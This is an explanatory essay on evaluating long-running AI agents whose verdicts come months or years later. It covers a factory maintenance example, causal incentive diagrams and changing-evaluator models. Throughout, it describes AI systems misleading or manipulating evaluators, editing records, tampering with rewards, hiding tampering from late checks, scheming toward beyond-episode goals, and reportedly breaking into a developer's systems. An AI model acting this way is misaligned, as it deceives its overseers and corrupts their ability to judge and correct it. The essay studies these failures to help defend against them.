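# Judging long-running AI agents months or years later, when they can influence their evaluators

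## What makes late verdicts on AI agents hard to use

An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal. Most agents in use in 2026 consist of a large language model and the software around it, which engineers call a harness. The harness runs the model in a loop, carries out its decisions through tools such as a code editor or an email account, and feeds the results back to it. A programmer can judge an agent's bug fix in minutes by running the tests. But it may take a year or more to find out whether a maintenance schedule or a research programme was worthwhile, and the agent keeps working during that time, often alongside the people who will judge it.

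The vocabulary for judging agents comes from reinforcement learning, a way of training in which a system tries actions, receives a score for them and shifts towards whatever scored well. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, set out the standard formal version. At each time step t the agent is in a state s and takes an action a, and it receives a reward r, which is a number that depends on both. The agent's policy, written π, is the rule by which it picks its actions. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of all the rewards with later ones counted at less:

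J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. A reward two years away counts for about 79 percent of its full value if γ is 0.99 per month, but about 8 percent if γ is 0.9 per month. The discount factor and the point at which training episodes end together set the optimization horizon, which is how far ahead a reward can be and still shape the actions that training teaches the agent to take.

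The evaluator is the person, panel or model whose judgment determines the agent's reward or continued use. The verdict is the evaluator's final judgment of a stretch of work. Because people are slow and expensive, developers often train a reward model on human or AI judgments and use it to score the agent's outputs. A world model instead simulates what would follow from an action, so that a planner or an evaluator can examine consequences that have not happened yet.

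Outcome-based feedback concerns results, such as whether the tests passed or the machine broke, while process-based feedback concerns the steps on the way, such as whether the agent kept within its permissions and left a complete record. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on agents that do long tasks. They found throughout that a single reward or pass/fail check at the end becomes less informative as the number of steps grows, and that researchers respond by scoring individual steps. They also see a risk in this remedy, because the step scores used to train an agent and those used to evaluate it may rest on the same assumptions about what counts as progress.

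Any score can be vulnerable to reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through behaviour the score's designers would reject if they understood it. On long tasks, this is common enough to distort measurements. The evaluation nonprofit METR reviewed apparent successes on tasks that take a human expert more than eight hours and judged at least 16 percent of them illegitimate, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a laborious checking process in which language models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs, several human reviewers examine them, and an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks from start to finish. This checking also depends on reviewers who are independent of the agent and on a record they can trust, and a supervisor may have neither when judging a year or two of real work.

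### A factory's maintenance plan

Suppose an agent plans a factory's maintenance for a year. It can skip a service, which saves $1 million now but creates a 30 percent chance of a $5 million breakdown the following year. The expected cost of the breakdown is 0.3 × $5 million = $1.5 million, so skipping the service loses $0.5 million on average. The factory's safety panel evaluates the agent, but the agent also briefs the panel every month and helps keep the failure log.

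A short optimization horizon is enough to make the agent choose wrongly here. With a discount factor of 0.6 per year, the breakdown counts for only 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 million dollars in the agent's training, which is less than the saving. Any factor below two thirds has the same effect. If the rewards stop at the end of the planning year, the breakdown does not count at all. The natural fix is to hold the agent accountable for the later result, so suppose the panel delays its verdict until the end of the following year.

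In seven cases out of ten, nothing breaks. The panel sees a factory that ran for two years and spent 1 million dollars less, and it praises a bad decision. In the other three cases there is a breakdown, and the panel has to work out whether the missing service caused it, or a cheap bearing, or an operator who overloaded the machine in spring. Working out how much each earlier action contributed to a later result is known as credit assignment. Even if the panel settles the cause, a single outcome depends too much on luck to show whether the decision was good. Skipping the service leaves the factory 1 million dollars ahead with probability 0.7 and 4 million behind with probability 0.3, so the average result is a loss of 0.5 million, with a standard deviation of about 2.3 million. The panel would need to see about 84 independent skips of the same kind for that average to be two standard errors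 below zero. It has seen one, and the effects of that one are mixed in with those of everything else the agent did that year.

All of this would happen even with an honest agent that never met the panel. The agent's briefings add another difficulty. If the agent stays on, the panel will have sat through up to twenty-four of them by the time it gives its verdict. Its members may have come to see the service as optional, or savings as the most important figure. The agent may also have drafted the failure log entry that attributes the breakdown to operator error. The agent need not plan any of this. If training rewards good verdicts, it reinforces briefings that happen to lead to them as readily as it reinforces good maintenance.

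A piece of notation shows where the trouble enters. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Work Agents*, write the assessment of an agent's work at time t as

Sₜ = V(T, E₀, τ, Eₜ, Oₜ)

T is the task and E₀ the initial workspace; τ is the record of actions and feedback so far, Eₜ the current workspace, and Oₜ the outcome to date. T and E₀ are set before the agent begins, but the agent has influenced the other three. That is harmless enough when V is a test suite and the job takes an afternoon, because the agent is supposed to change the workspace. But V has no time index, so the formula treats it as fixed. In the factory, V is the panel, which by the second year is no longer the one that hired the agent.

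A supervisor can solve either problem and still have the other. A panel in another city with its own sensors on the machines would be beyond the agent's influence, but it still could not tell from one breakdown whether the skip was to blame. Even a flawless causal analysis would be unreliable if the agent had edited the log it was based on. Some measures help with one problem but worsen the other. More frequent briefings, for example, would make it easier to trace the breakdown to its cause, but would also give the agent more chances to sway the panel.

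### The case for waiting

Judging the work at once would avoid much of this, but a lot of work that looks hard to check becomes easier to check later. On the day a strategy memo arrives, its readers can assess little beyond the reasoning. Six months later, some of its predictions have come true or failed, and decisions based on it have had consequences. Forecasts resolve in the same way, and running code in production shows whether it works. The maintenance plan also becomes easier to judge with time. It fits what Xu and colleagues call work persistence, the degree to which responsibility stays open after the agent has delivered, either because other people still have to assess or approve the result or because later events force someone to revisit it.

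Developers have their own reason to want late verdicts. Reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but developers find it harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a new research direction. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays this point from MIT Technology Review. It also reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems and that its staff considered none of them useful. To get better at such work, an agent needs some signal of quality, and part of that signal exists only months later.

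Even after two years, experts can still disagree about whether a research agenda was any good, or whether a theory of what goes on inside a model is conceptually sound. For such work, the supervisor learns little by waiting, and the agent has two more years to influence the evaluators.

### The costs of waiting

A late verdict can't prevent losses that build up before it arrives. If the agent skips one comparable service in every month of the planning year, the expected loss reaches 6 million dollars before the panel rules on any of them. The panel also learns slowly, because it reaches only one verdict every two years and, by the arithmetic above, needs 84.

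A late verdict may also arrive after the model it judges has been replaced. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) records that Anthropic upgraded its Fable model from version 5.1 to 5.2 on 9 November 2026. OpenAI's models have changed just as fast. METR added a measurement of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and had added GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 by the following April. By November 2026, the model in the news was GPT-6 Astra. A factory that gave its maintenance to an agent in November 2025 and waited two years would be judging a model several versions out of date. The verdict may come too late to correct the policy that skipped the maintenance, though it could still serve as training data for a successor or as a warning to the next customer.

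The rest of the system changes too. *The Horizon Gap* reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness, so updating the harness alone can give the supervisor a different agent from the one being judged. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (2026), a guide for engineers whose agents work for days or weeks, already treats changes in the world during a wait, and changes to the code during a task, as design problems. If the verdict comes two years later, the factory may have new machines and a new safety panel.

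### How long agents work unattended

News reports about agents that can do "a week's work" are easy to misread. METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long a human expert needs to do them. It is the task length at which an agent succeeds with a given reliability, usually 50 percent. The agent is typically several times faster than the human, and the time horizon doesn't indicate how long anyone waits for a verdict.

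On that scale, frontier models have reached tasks of about one human work week, and the length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a report on METR's update of 20 November 2026. If the trend held, task length would grow from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour working year in about twenty months, but it is far from certain that it will. METR had warned in May that its older set of tasks gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours, and the full title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes the words "are getting harder to measure".

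Figures from inside the companies are much lower. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help and fail 75 percent of complex coding tasks in inference, the software that runs trained models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such internal data with benchmark extrapolations. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The internal figures are probably the better guide for a supervisor with a messy real task.

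Running times are even shorter in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the coding agent Claude Code worked for a median of about 45 seconds before stopping, and that only one stretch of work in a thousand lasted more than about 45 minutes. The paper covers the months up to early 2026, so its figures are becoming dated. Anthropic concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them.

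*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours with no researcher steering them. An earlier version had taken dozens of agents 11 days under a researcher's direction. The 1,000 agents were still supervised, as a classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran. Their work could also be judged without delay, because they wrote in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof, and a grader checked what they submitted to the shared repository.

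Longer spans of agent work turn out to be chains of short sessions. The developer Dan Holloran has had agents working on eight code repositories for five months. Holloran (2026) explains in *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* that a session starts five times a day, the agent proposes changes, and he reviews and merges them before the next session builds on them.

Two years is about 600 times as long as the run that produced the Fermat proof, and no published experiment has had an agent work towards a verdict that far off while in regular contact with its evaluators. But the problem can already arise, because a short run can have effects that take years to appear. An agent can cancel a machine's scheduled maintenance in a second, and the machine may fail a year later. A series of short sessions can also influence evaluators over a long period if each leaves behind a briefing or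 log entry that people are still reading when they judge the agent.

### The order of the supervisor's decisions

The supervisor has to make some decisions before the agent starts, because afterwards the agent can affect them. The supervisor of the factory first looks for ways the agent could influence the panel or the log, then decides whose judgment will count if the panel's members or their views have changed by the time of the verdict. The supervisor can then fix the criteria, the evaluators and the records, and put them out of the agent's reach. While the agent works, the supervisor chooses how much to judge before the outcomes are known, and whether to show the panel simulated outcomes instead of real ones. Once it is known whether the machine broke down, someone must divide the credit among the year's actions. Finally, the supervisor decides whether to retrain the evaluator on the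 agent's own work. That training is another way for the agent to influence its judge, so the supervisor has to return to the first step.

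## Finding how an agent can influence its future evaluator

An agent can affect the evaluator's verdict in four ways besides doing good work. It can change what the evaluator believes, as when the factory agent's briefings describe a skipped service as low-risk. It can change the evaluator's standards, such as how much weight the panel gives to savings. It can change the records, such as the failure log. And it can take control of the reward mechanism, which includes the software that stores the panel's ratings and the data engineers use to retrain a reward model. Tampering means changing the evaluator, the records or the reward mechanism instead of doing the task well. An influence incentive exists whenever the best-scoring policy changes the evaluator or the evidence.

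*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between influencing the reward function, including the human feedback that trains it, and influencing the information the reward function receives about the world. The two are easy to separate when the evaluator is a computer program. A human panel both holds the information and applies the standards, so a single briefing can affect both.

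The paper's running example is a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function rewards rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the reward function. The agent can also step on squares that switch the reward for rocks or for diamonds between −1 and +1. The best-scoring policy sets both to +1 and collects everything. An agent that plans to protect its current reward function acts less conspicuously, walking around the user to avoid the correction and continuing to collect rocks. A list of ways an agent can influence its evaluator therefore has to include omissions, such as an inspection that the factory agent never schedules.

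The easiest way to make the list is to work backwards from the verdict. The supervisor writes down everything the panel will look at and who or what produces each item, then keeps tracing the sources back until it is clear whether the agent can affect them.

### The path test

A causal influence diagram puts this list into a form that allows proofs. Its nodes are joined by arrows that never form a loop. A square node is a decision by the agent, a diamond is a reward (called a utility node), and a circle is anything else that matters. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. Any other arrow means that the first node can directly affect the second.

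In the factory, the decision is the agent's choice of policy for the whole period, and the reward is the panel's verdict. The arrows are:

- policy → condition of the machines → breakdowns → failure log → panel's beliefs → verdict
- policy → failure log
- policy → briefings → panel's beliefs
- briefings → panel's standards → verdict

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) proved a test for instrumental control incentives in diagrams with one decision. An agent has such an incentive on a variable X when controlling X is a means to reward. A diagram allows this incentive if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to a reward.

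The briefings affect the verdict through both the panel's beliefs and its standards, so the agent could have an incentive to control them. The same applies to the failure log. The true condition of the machines is also on a path from the policy to the verdict. The supervisor wants this, because otherwise the agent would gain nothing by maintaining the machines. The price of spare parts may also affect the verdict, but no arrow leads to it from the policy, so the agent can't have an incentive to control it.

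The test doesn't separate welcome incentives from unwelcome ones, so the supervisor has to do that and then remove the arrows behind the unwelcome ones. Independent sensors would cut the arrow from the policy to the log, and keeping the panel away from the briefings would cut two more. The supervisor should also check that the agent's score still depends on the machines. If the agent writes every log entry itself and the panel sees nothing else, that link may be lost because the arrow from breakdowns to the log is missing in practice.

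### A path is only a possible incentive

The definition behind the test compares two expected rewards. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy π*,

E[ U with X as it would be under decision d ] ≠ E[ U ]

Both sides assume that the agent follows π* and has made the same observations. On the left, X alone takes the value it would have had if the agent had made some other decision d, and U is the resulting reward.

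As an invented example, suppose skipping the service leaves a 30 percent chance of a breakdown. The panel always approves a factory with no breakdown and no service bill. If the factory paid for the service, the panel approves it 85 percent of the time, because of the expense. After a breakdown, the panel approves 20 percent of the time if the briefings were candid and 70 percent if they were reassuring. Skipping the service with candid briefings therefore earns approval with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76, which is lower than the 0.85 from servicing the machine. Skipping it with reassuring briefings earns approval with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.91, which is higher. The chance to influence the panel has changed the maintenance decision as well as the briefings.

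Under this definition, the agent has an incentive to control the briefings, because changing only them from reassuring to candid lowers expected approval from 0.91 to 0.76. It also has an incentive to control the machine's condition, because changing only that to what it would be after a service raises expected approval from 0.91 to 1. But an incentive to control something doesn't guarantee that the agent will look after it. The best policy still neglects the machine, because servicing it costs money and the panel notices the expense.

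Everitt and colleagues note that a diagram can't show which of two incentives is stronger. The designer must also know the causal relations, and diagrams handle relations that change over time badly. Over two years, the agent could gain a new email account, or the panel could gain a member who used to work with the agent. A supervisor who draws the diagram only at the start will miss the arrows these changes add.

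The test is more trustworthy when it finds no path than when it finds one. If there is no path, there is no incentive, whatever the numbers, provided that the diagram is right. A path shows only that some set of numbers would create an incentive. Everitt and colleagues wrote in their 2019 paper that a diagram can rule out such goals but can never establish that they exist. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) links the same kind of path to intention by proving that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the outcome helps it obtain reward. An agent may still influence its evaluators without an incentive, because the definition leaves out side effects that do nothing for its score.

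*Agent Incentives* describes a redesign for a recommender system that earns reward for clicks and can gain by changing its users' opinions. Its designers could instead reward it for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts the users would make with their original opinions, so that changing those opinions no longer increases its reward. The factory could similarly use a prediction of what the panel would have said before meeting the agent. The prediction must accurately describe that earlier panel. If its training data come from people who have already sat through the briefings, it will reflect the agent's influence.

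### Experiments on misled evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training makes models better at misleading people. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually trains a model to score highly on a reward model. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the programs, passing the two simplest tests stood in for human ratings. Then 35 freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program.

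Training raised the evaluators' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. On the story questions, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted rose from 41 to 65 percent with one reward model and from 47 to 70 percent with another. On programs, it rose from 30 to 48 percent. The student evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become careless. Some faulty programs passed every test their evaluator wrote.

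A flaw in the training may explain much of the result on the story questions. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* shows that the code cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 percent of the examples lacked the information needed to find the right answer. The reward model was not given the story, so it could reward only answers that sounded right. The critics reran one of the two story settings with full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent over training, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy fell to near chance but the reward hacking didn't return, which suggests that the original finding is fragile. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, but they found that the code had also cut off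 about a third of the programming problems. Wen's team defended the missing information as realistic, because human evaluators often can't check everything either.

The criticism makes the study much weaker evidence about ordinary training, but the flawed version may be more relevant to late verdicts. A panel that reads a tidy summary two years later, and can't inspect the bearing as it was, is in a similar position to a reward model that never saw the story.

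Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied ratings from users instead of hired annotators. They repeatedly retrained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded. In another, a user asked for advice, acted on it, and then rated the rest of the conversation partly according to how the action had turned out. The model learned to leave out the risks of harmful actions, because the simulated users who took them enjoyed the results and gave higher ratings. The researchers call this setup unrealistic, but it is the closest to the factory, because the model raises its score by first changing the situation of the person who gives the score.

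The experiments also varied how many users rewarded bad behaviour. In therapy-style conversations, when only 2 percent of users gave good ratings for harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognize those users and treated the others properly. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were the same as before training. A supervisor who samples the agent's conversations at random could easily miss behaviour this selective.

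Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. But users reveal information about themselves in conversation. The factory panel is similar to users in this way, because the agent has met its members and knows what worries each of them.

More recent work covers stronger models, though mostly in single conversations or tasks. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) notes that language models match or exceed human persuaders in several studies with human participants. It also shows that researchers score persuasion in different ways, including an AI judge's rating, the listener's own report of a changed belief, and a concrete event such as a payment. Only some of these scores are relevant to whether an agent could change a panel's mind. In an early test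 in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026), an AI judge looked for manipulation without being told which models had instructions to behave badly. The judge consistently rated those models as more manipulative, but its detection rates varied between runs, and the test didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

The results for AI judges are more worrying. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) rewrote the reasoning of web agents while leaving their actions and observations unchanged. Across 800 runs, this alone raised the rate at which leading AI judges approved failed work by up to 90 percent. Invented signs of progress worked better than changes of style, and giving the judge more computing time helped but did not solve the problem. Because researchers did the rewriting, the experiment shows how vulnerable the judges are, but not how often agents would exploit them. For the factory,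 the obvious precaution is to have an AI judge compare the agent's account with the sensor data.

According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026), OpenAI's agents broke into the company's own systems during internal tests, and some tried to hide it. A supervisor should therefore include the reward mechanism in the diagram even if the agent has no official access to it.

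### Whether a longer delay catches tampering or selects for it

Some alignment researchers argue that waiting longer to judge an agent that fakes good results can make matters worse. Suppose a developer rewards a coding agent according to the server logs and user reports from the first hour after each release, and the agent learns to fake the logs. Weeks later the developer notices that customers aren't coming back, marks those releases as failures and retrains the agent. The agent may learn not to tamper at all, or only to avoid tampering that comes to light within weeks, since both lessons fit the new data equally well. If the developer keeps extending the delay, the tampering that remains will be the kind that takes longest to discover.

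The strength of the argument depends on how often agents learn to stop tampering and how often they learn to hide it for longer. Suppose that of 100 candidate agents, 60 are honest, 36 tamper in ways that come to light within a year, and 4 tamper in ways that don't. If the developer discards every agent caught within a year, 64 remain and 4 of them tamper. The share of long-lived tampering rises from 4 to about 6 percent, but total tampering falls from 40 percent to 6. Discarding the caught agents is therefore worthwhile unless long-lived tampering is far more harmful than the kind caught within a year. If the developer instead retrains the 36, and a quarter of them learn to hide their tampering for longer, there are 13 long-lived tamperers among 100 agents, more than three times as many as before. No one has measured what fraction would actually learn this. The nearest evidence comes from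 Williams and colleagues, who used an AI filter to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In a booking task, the model stopped lying about completed bookings, which users would probably have discovered anyway, and learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to notice. The filter judged conversations immediately, so this result shows how a model can adapt to a check but doesn't show what happens when the check comes after a long delay.

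One reply is that tampering hurts the company that employs the agent. A business that loses money to faked logs has good reason to find the cause, much as it would with a dishonest employee, and even a very capable agent would find it hard to hide every trace for years. But the company may only need the visible incidents to stop. If retraining stops them, managers under pressure from competitors have little reason to pay for an investigation into what caused them. The reply is stronger when the company itself loses money, as it does when a machine breaks, than when other people bear the damage.

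Another reply is that a check that takes a year allows too few rounds of selection to put much pressure on agents to fool it, since developers improve agents mostly through design and through trial and error over days or weeks. The check may also stay reliable if developers use it only to decide whether to keep an agent in service and never train on the results. This seems the best reply, but it depends on developers' restraint. They will want their agents to pass the yearly check, and they can train a model to predict its results and then train the agent on those predictions every day, which would put strong pressure on the agent to fool the check. A supervisor can avoid this by keeping some late findings out of training, but this gives up some of the learning that made late verdicts attractive.

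### Whether agents pursue verdicts years away

Whether an agent acts on these incentives depends on what training has taught it to pursue, and developers can't train much on episodes that last a year. Even if they ran a thousand such episodes in parallel, they could correct the agent only once a year. So an agent that works towards an evaluation two years away will have learned to do so mainly from much shorter tasks.

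Researchers who expect this to happen point out that a system trained to predict events 1, 10 and 100 minutes ahead may well be able to predict events 1,000 minutes ahead. Training on horizons from a second to a month spans a factor of more than two million, and extending that to two years adds a factor of only 24. Developers also have good reason to push for longer horizons, because a plan to make money in the next 100 minutes is nearly useless. They could train a model on ten thousand historical examples of one-year plans, or teach it to predict its own later judgments.

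The sceptics answer that a longer task is usually a different task. Reducing reported crime over ten minutes has little in common with reducing it over ten years, so training on the short version doesn't determine what the agent will pursue in the long one. They think a general habit of following instructions is more likely to carry over, because the agent sees instructions in every episode but may never observe its reward. The agent is also bad at fooling people early in training, so doing what they ask is the best way to get a high score.

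The reply to the sceptics is that "do what the person would rate highly" fits the training data at least as well as "do what the person asks", and earns more reward whenever the two differ. This is probably the hardest point for the sceptics to answer, because the experiments on ratings show models learning to exploit that difference. But those experiments used very short tasks. Williams and colleagues extended training to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two steps, which they attributed to unstable training. The result is therefore weak evidence for either side.

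Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* clarifies the disagreement between the two sides. It defines an episode as the period over which training actively pushes a model to care about the consequences of its actions, and calls goals that extend past this period beyond-episode goals. A model might acquire one because nothing in training gave its goal a time limit. Or it might behave well in training to protect a later aim, and training would then reward that behaviour. Training can also work against such goals, because a model that sacrifices reward now for something after the episode scores worse. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list from the evaluation organization Apollo Research, describes a model that pleases its overseers now to achieve something else later. The strongest argument that reward-seeking makes a model harder to correct during training applies to this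 kind of model, but whether reward-seeking has this effect is still an open question.

On Carlsmith's definition, the supervisor's procedure can lengthen the episode. A developer might give the factory agent a provisional reward each month and revise it when the panel delivers its verdict. Each task lasts only a month, but training on the revised rewards favours actions that the panel rates highly after two years. An agent trained this way could pursue a favourable verdict without any beyond-episode goal.

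At the other extreme, Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes models that seek reward only for their current action. They are as useful as other reward-seeking models and behave like them in typical cases, but may be less likely to seize power. Such a model would have no reason to plan a two-year campaign to win over the panel, but it could still influence the verdict. If the panel rates each monthly briefing, an agent that cares only about this month's rating will learn to be reassuring, and the panel will hear twenty-four reassuring briefings before it judges the work. In a diagram whose only reward is this month's rating, no path runs through the panel's standards two years from now. The test would therefore correctly find no incentive to change those standards, even though the briefings would change them.

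## Choosing whose judgment counts when the evaluator changes

Suppose the factory's panel put safety first when the agent arrived but puts savings first by the time it gives its verdict. It would now approve of a year of skipped services that it would have condemned under its original priorities. The supervisor can go by the panel's original views, its views at the time of the verdict, the views it would have reached without the agent, or some combination of these. Measuring the views more accurately can't settle the choice, because a supervisor who knew them all exactly would still have to decide which ones count.

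### A model with a changing evaluator

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a formal model of this choice. The usual model in reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process, has one reward function that never changes. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, lets the reward function change along with the evaluator:

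M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of possible world states, A is the set of actions, and Θ is the set of the evaluator's possible cognitive states. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how the evaluator rates the agent, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a leads from world state s and cognitive state θ to s′ and θ′, so the agent's actions can change the evaluator as well as the world. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the rating that an evaluator in state θ would give the step from s to s′ through action a. The evaluator can rate any step, including one that happened when they were in a different cognitive state.

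For each θ, some policy maximizes the expected sum of ratings R_θ over the H steps of an episode. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy does this for every θ that can occur.

Saying that an agent influenced someone requires a baseline, and Carroll and colleagues use π_noop, a policy that does nothing at every step. They call the probability distribution over sequences of the evaluator's cognitive states under π_noop the natural reward evolution. A policy influences the evaluator if it produces a different distribution, and an objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy under it influences the evaluator. This definition is wider than the one behind the path test because it also counts side effects that don't increase the agent's reward.

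### Bob and the conspiracy content

In the paper's main example, an AI system can show a user, Bob, conspiracy content or do nothing. Showing it makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state of mind. In his natural state, Bob rates each showing at −100 and each step of inaction at +10. As a conspiracy theorist, he rates them at +100 and −100. The system's best policy is never to show the content if judged by Bob's natural ratings, and always to show it if judged by his ratings as a conspiracy theorist, so the setting is normatively ambiguous.

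Suppose Bob rates every step according to his state of mind at the time, as people do when they click on recommendations. The totals are then:

| Steps | Always show | Never show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | −100 + 100 = 0 | 20 |
| 3 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 |

The first showing earns the system 110 points less than doing nothing, and each later one earns it 90 more, so converting Bob yields a net gain from the third step onward.

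Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for finite settings with two cognitive states and no chance events, in which a particular action switches the evaluator permanently from θ₀ to θ₁. (Bob's case is slightly different, since he recovers when the system stops.) Let r̄ be a policy's average rating per step over an endless run, with the evaluator rating each step at the time. Suppose some policy π satisfies

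r̄(π, after the switch to θ₁) − max r̄(π′, staying at θ₀) > ε

for a positive ε, where the maximum covers every policy π′ that never causes the switch. Then maximizing the sum of these ratings creates an influence incentive once the horizon H is long enough. The proof sets a fixed cost against a growing gain. The agent can reach the switch in a limited number of steps, so getting there costs a limited number of points, while the advantage afterwards keeps growing with H.

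A higher rating after the switch may not mean that anything has improved. In another of the paper's examples, the influenced person just marks more generously. They give 5 points for inaction and 0 for influence beforehand, and 25 and 20 afterwards. The person prefers inaction both times, but a system that adds up the ratings keeps influencing them until the last step, because 20 is more than 5. Defending the sum in Bob's case, on the grounds that converting him is right if he really gains 100 points a step, requires assuming that a point means the same to him before and after the conversion.

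### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. Most of them add up ratings over all the steps and differ in whose ratings they use.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | Attraction | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The evaluator at each step | Each moment belongs to the person living through it | Converting the evaluator pays if the horizon is long enough |
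| Final reward | The evaluator at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The evaluator at the start | Changing the evaluator's mind doesn't change the rating | Locks in early views, and can still lead the agent to change the person |
| Natural shifts reward | The evaluator as they would have been at each step without the agent | Leaves room for ordinary growth | Gives no credit for growth the agent made possible, and can still reward influence |
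| Constrained real-time reward | The evaluator at each step, but only under policies that leave the natural evolution unchanged | Rules out influence | Often leaves inaction as the only option |
| Myopic reward | The evaluator at the current step, ignoring all later ones | The agent gains nothing from later changes of mind | Still rewards influence that pays at once, and makes the agent less capable |
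| Privileged reward | One chosen evaluator, real or ideal | Works well if the choice is right | Somebody has to make the choice, and pursuing it can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the evaluator that could occur | No version ends up worse off than without the agent | Often permits only inaction |

Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total rating of policy π from an evaluator in state θ, and let π_noop be the policy of doing nothing. A policy is unambiguously desirable if EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ. Pareto-unambiguous desirability (ParetoUD) picks one of these policies that no other can beat for one θ without doing worse for another. For Bob, only inaction qualifies. Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, but every version of Taylor thinks staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career.

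One could also combine the candidates' judgments. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes a weighted average of the utilities of a person's different selves. Carroll and colleagues object that someone must choose the weights, and that reassessing them at every decision can lead to inconsistent plans. A supervisor also faces the risk that the agent may still gain by changing the final panel if that panel has any weight.

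### Final reward and the ordinary late verdict

When the panel gives a single verdict at the end, by the standards it holds then, the agent is working for final reward. This removes the deterrent in Bob's case. When Bob rated each step at the time, the system lost 100 points for the first showing. Under final reward, converted Bob rates that step too, and gives it +100. Over three steps, the system earns 300 by converting him and 30 by leaving him alone. A shorter horizon doesn't help, because even over a single step it earns 100 by converting him instead of 10. In this respect, a late verdict on the whole period is worse than monthly ratings that aren't revised later, because monthly ratings at least penalize the agent for displeasing the panel before the panel changes.

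Models can also influence their evaluators during ordinary training. In RLHF, annotators usually compare a model's responses after reading them, so anything in a response that sways the annotator can also affect the rating. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain flattery and deception by language models.

### Initial reward and lock-in

Going by the panel's original views can fail if the system has already influenced the panel by the time it learns those views. The approach works for Bob if the system learns his preferences while he is in his natural state. If it learns them after he has become a conspiracy theorist, its best policy is to keep showing him the content, and to convert him again if he ever drifts away. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Learning his preferences again every few months may not help, because a locked-in Bob will ask for more of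 the same.

Initial reward can also lead an assistant to change the person whose wishes it serves. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to write, but once he lives as a poet he hates it. The assistant keeps encouraging him because the original Derek would have wanted it to.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects more broadly that any fixed statement of values will misfit situations the AI system itself brings about, because the terms change their meaning. In the factory, "serviced on time" makes sense while technicians follow a calendar. If the agent replaces the calendar with sensors that call for work when a part wears down, that criterion may no longer apply to anything. The objection is weaker against standards such as money lost or people injured, which will mean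 much the same in two years.

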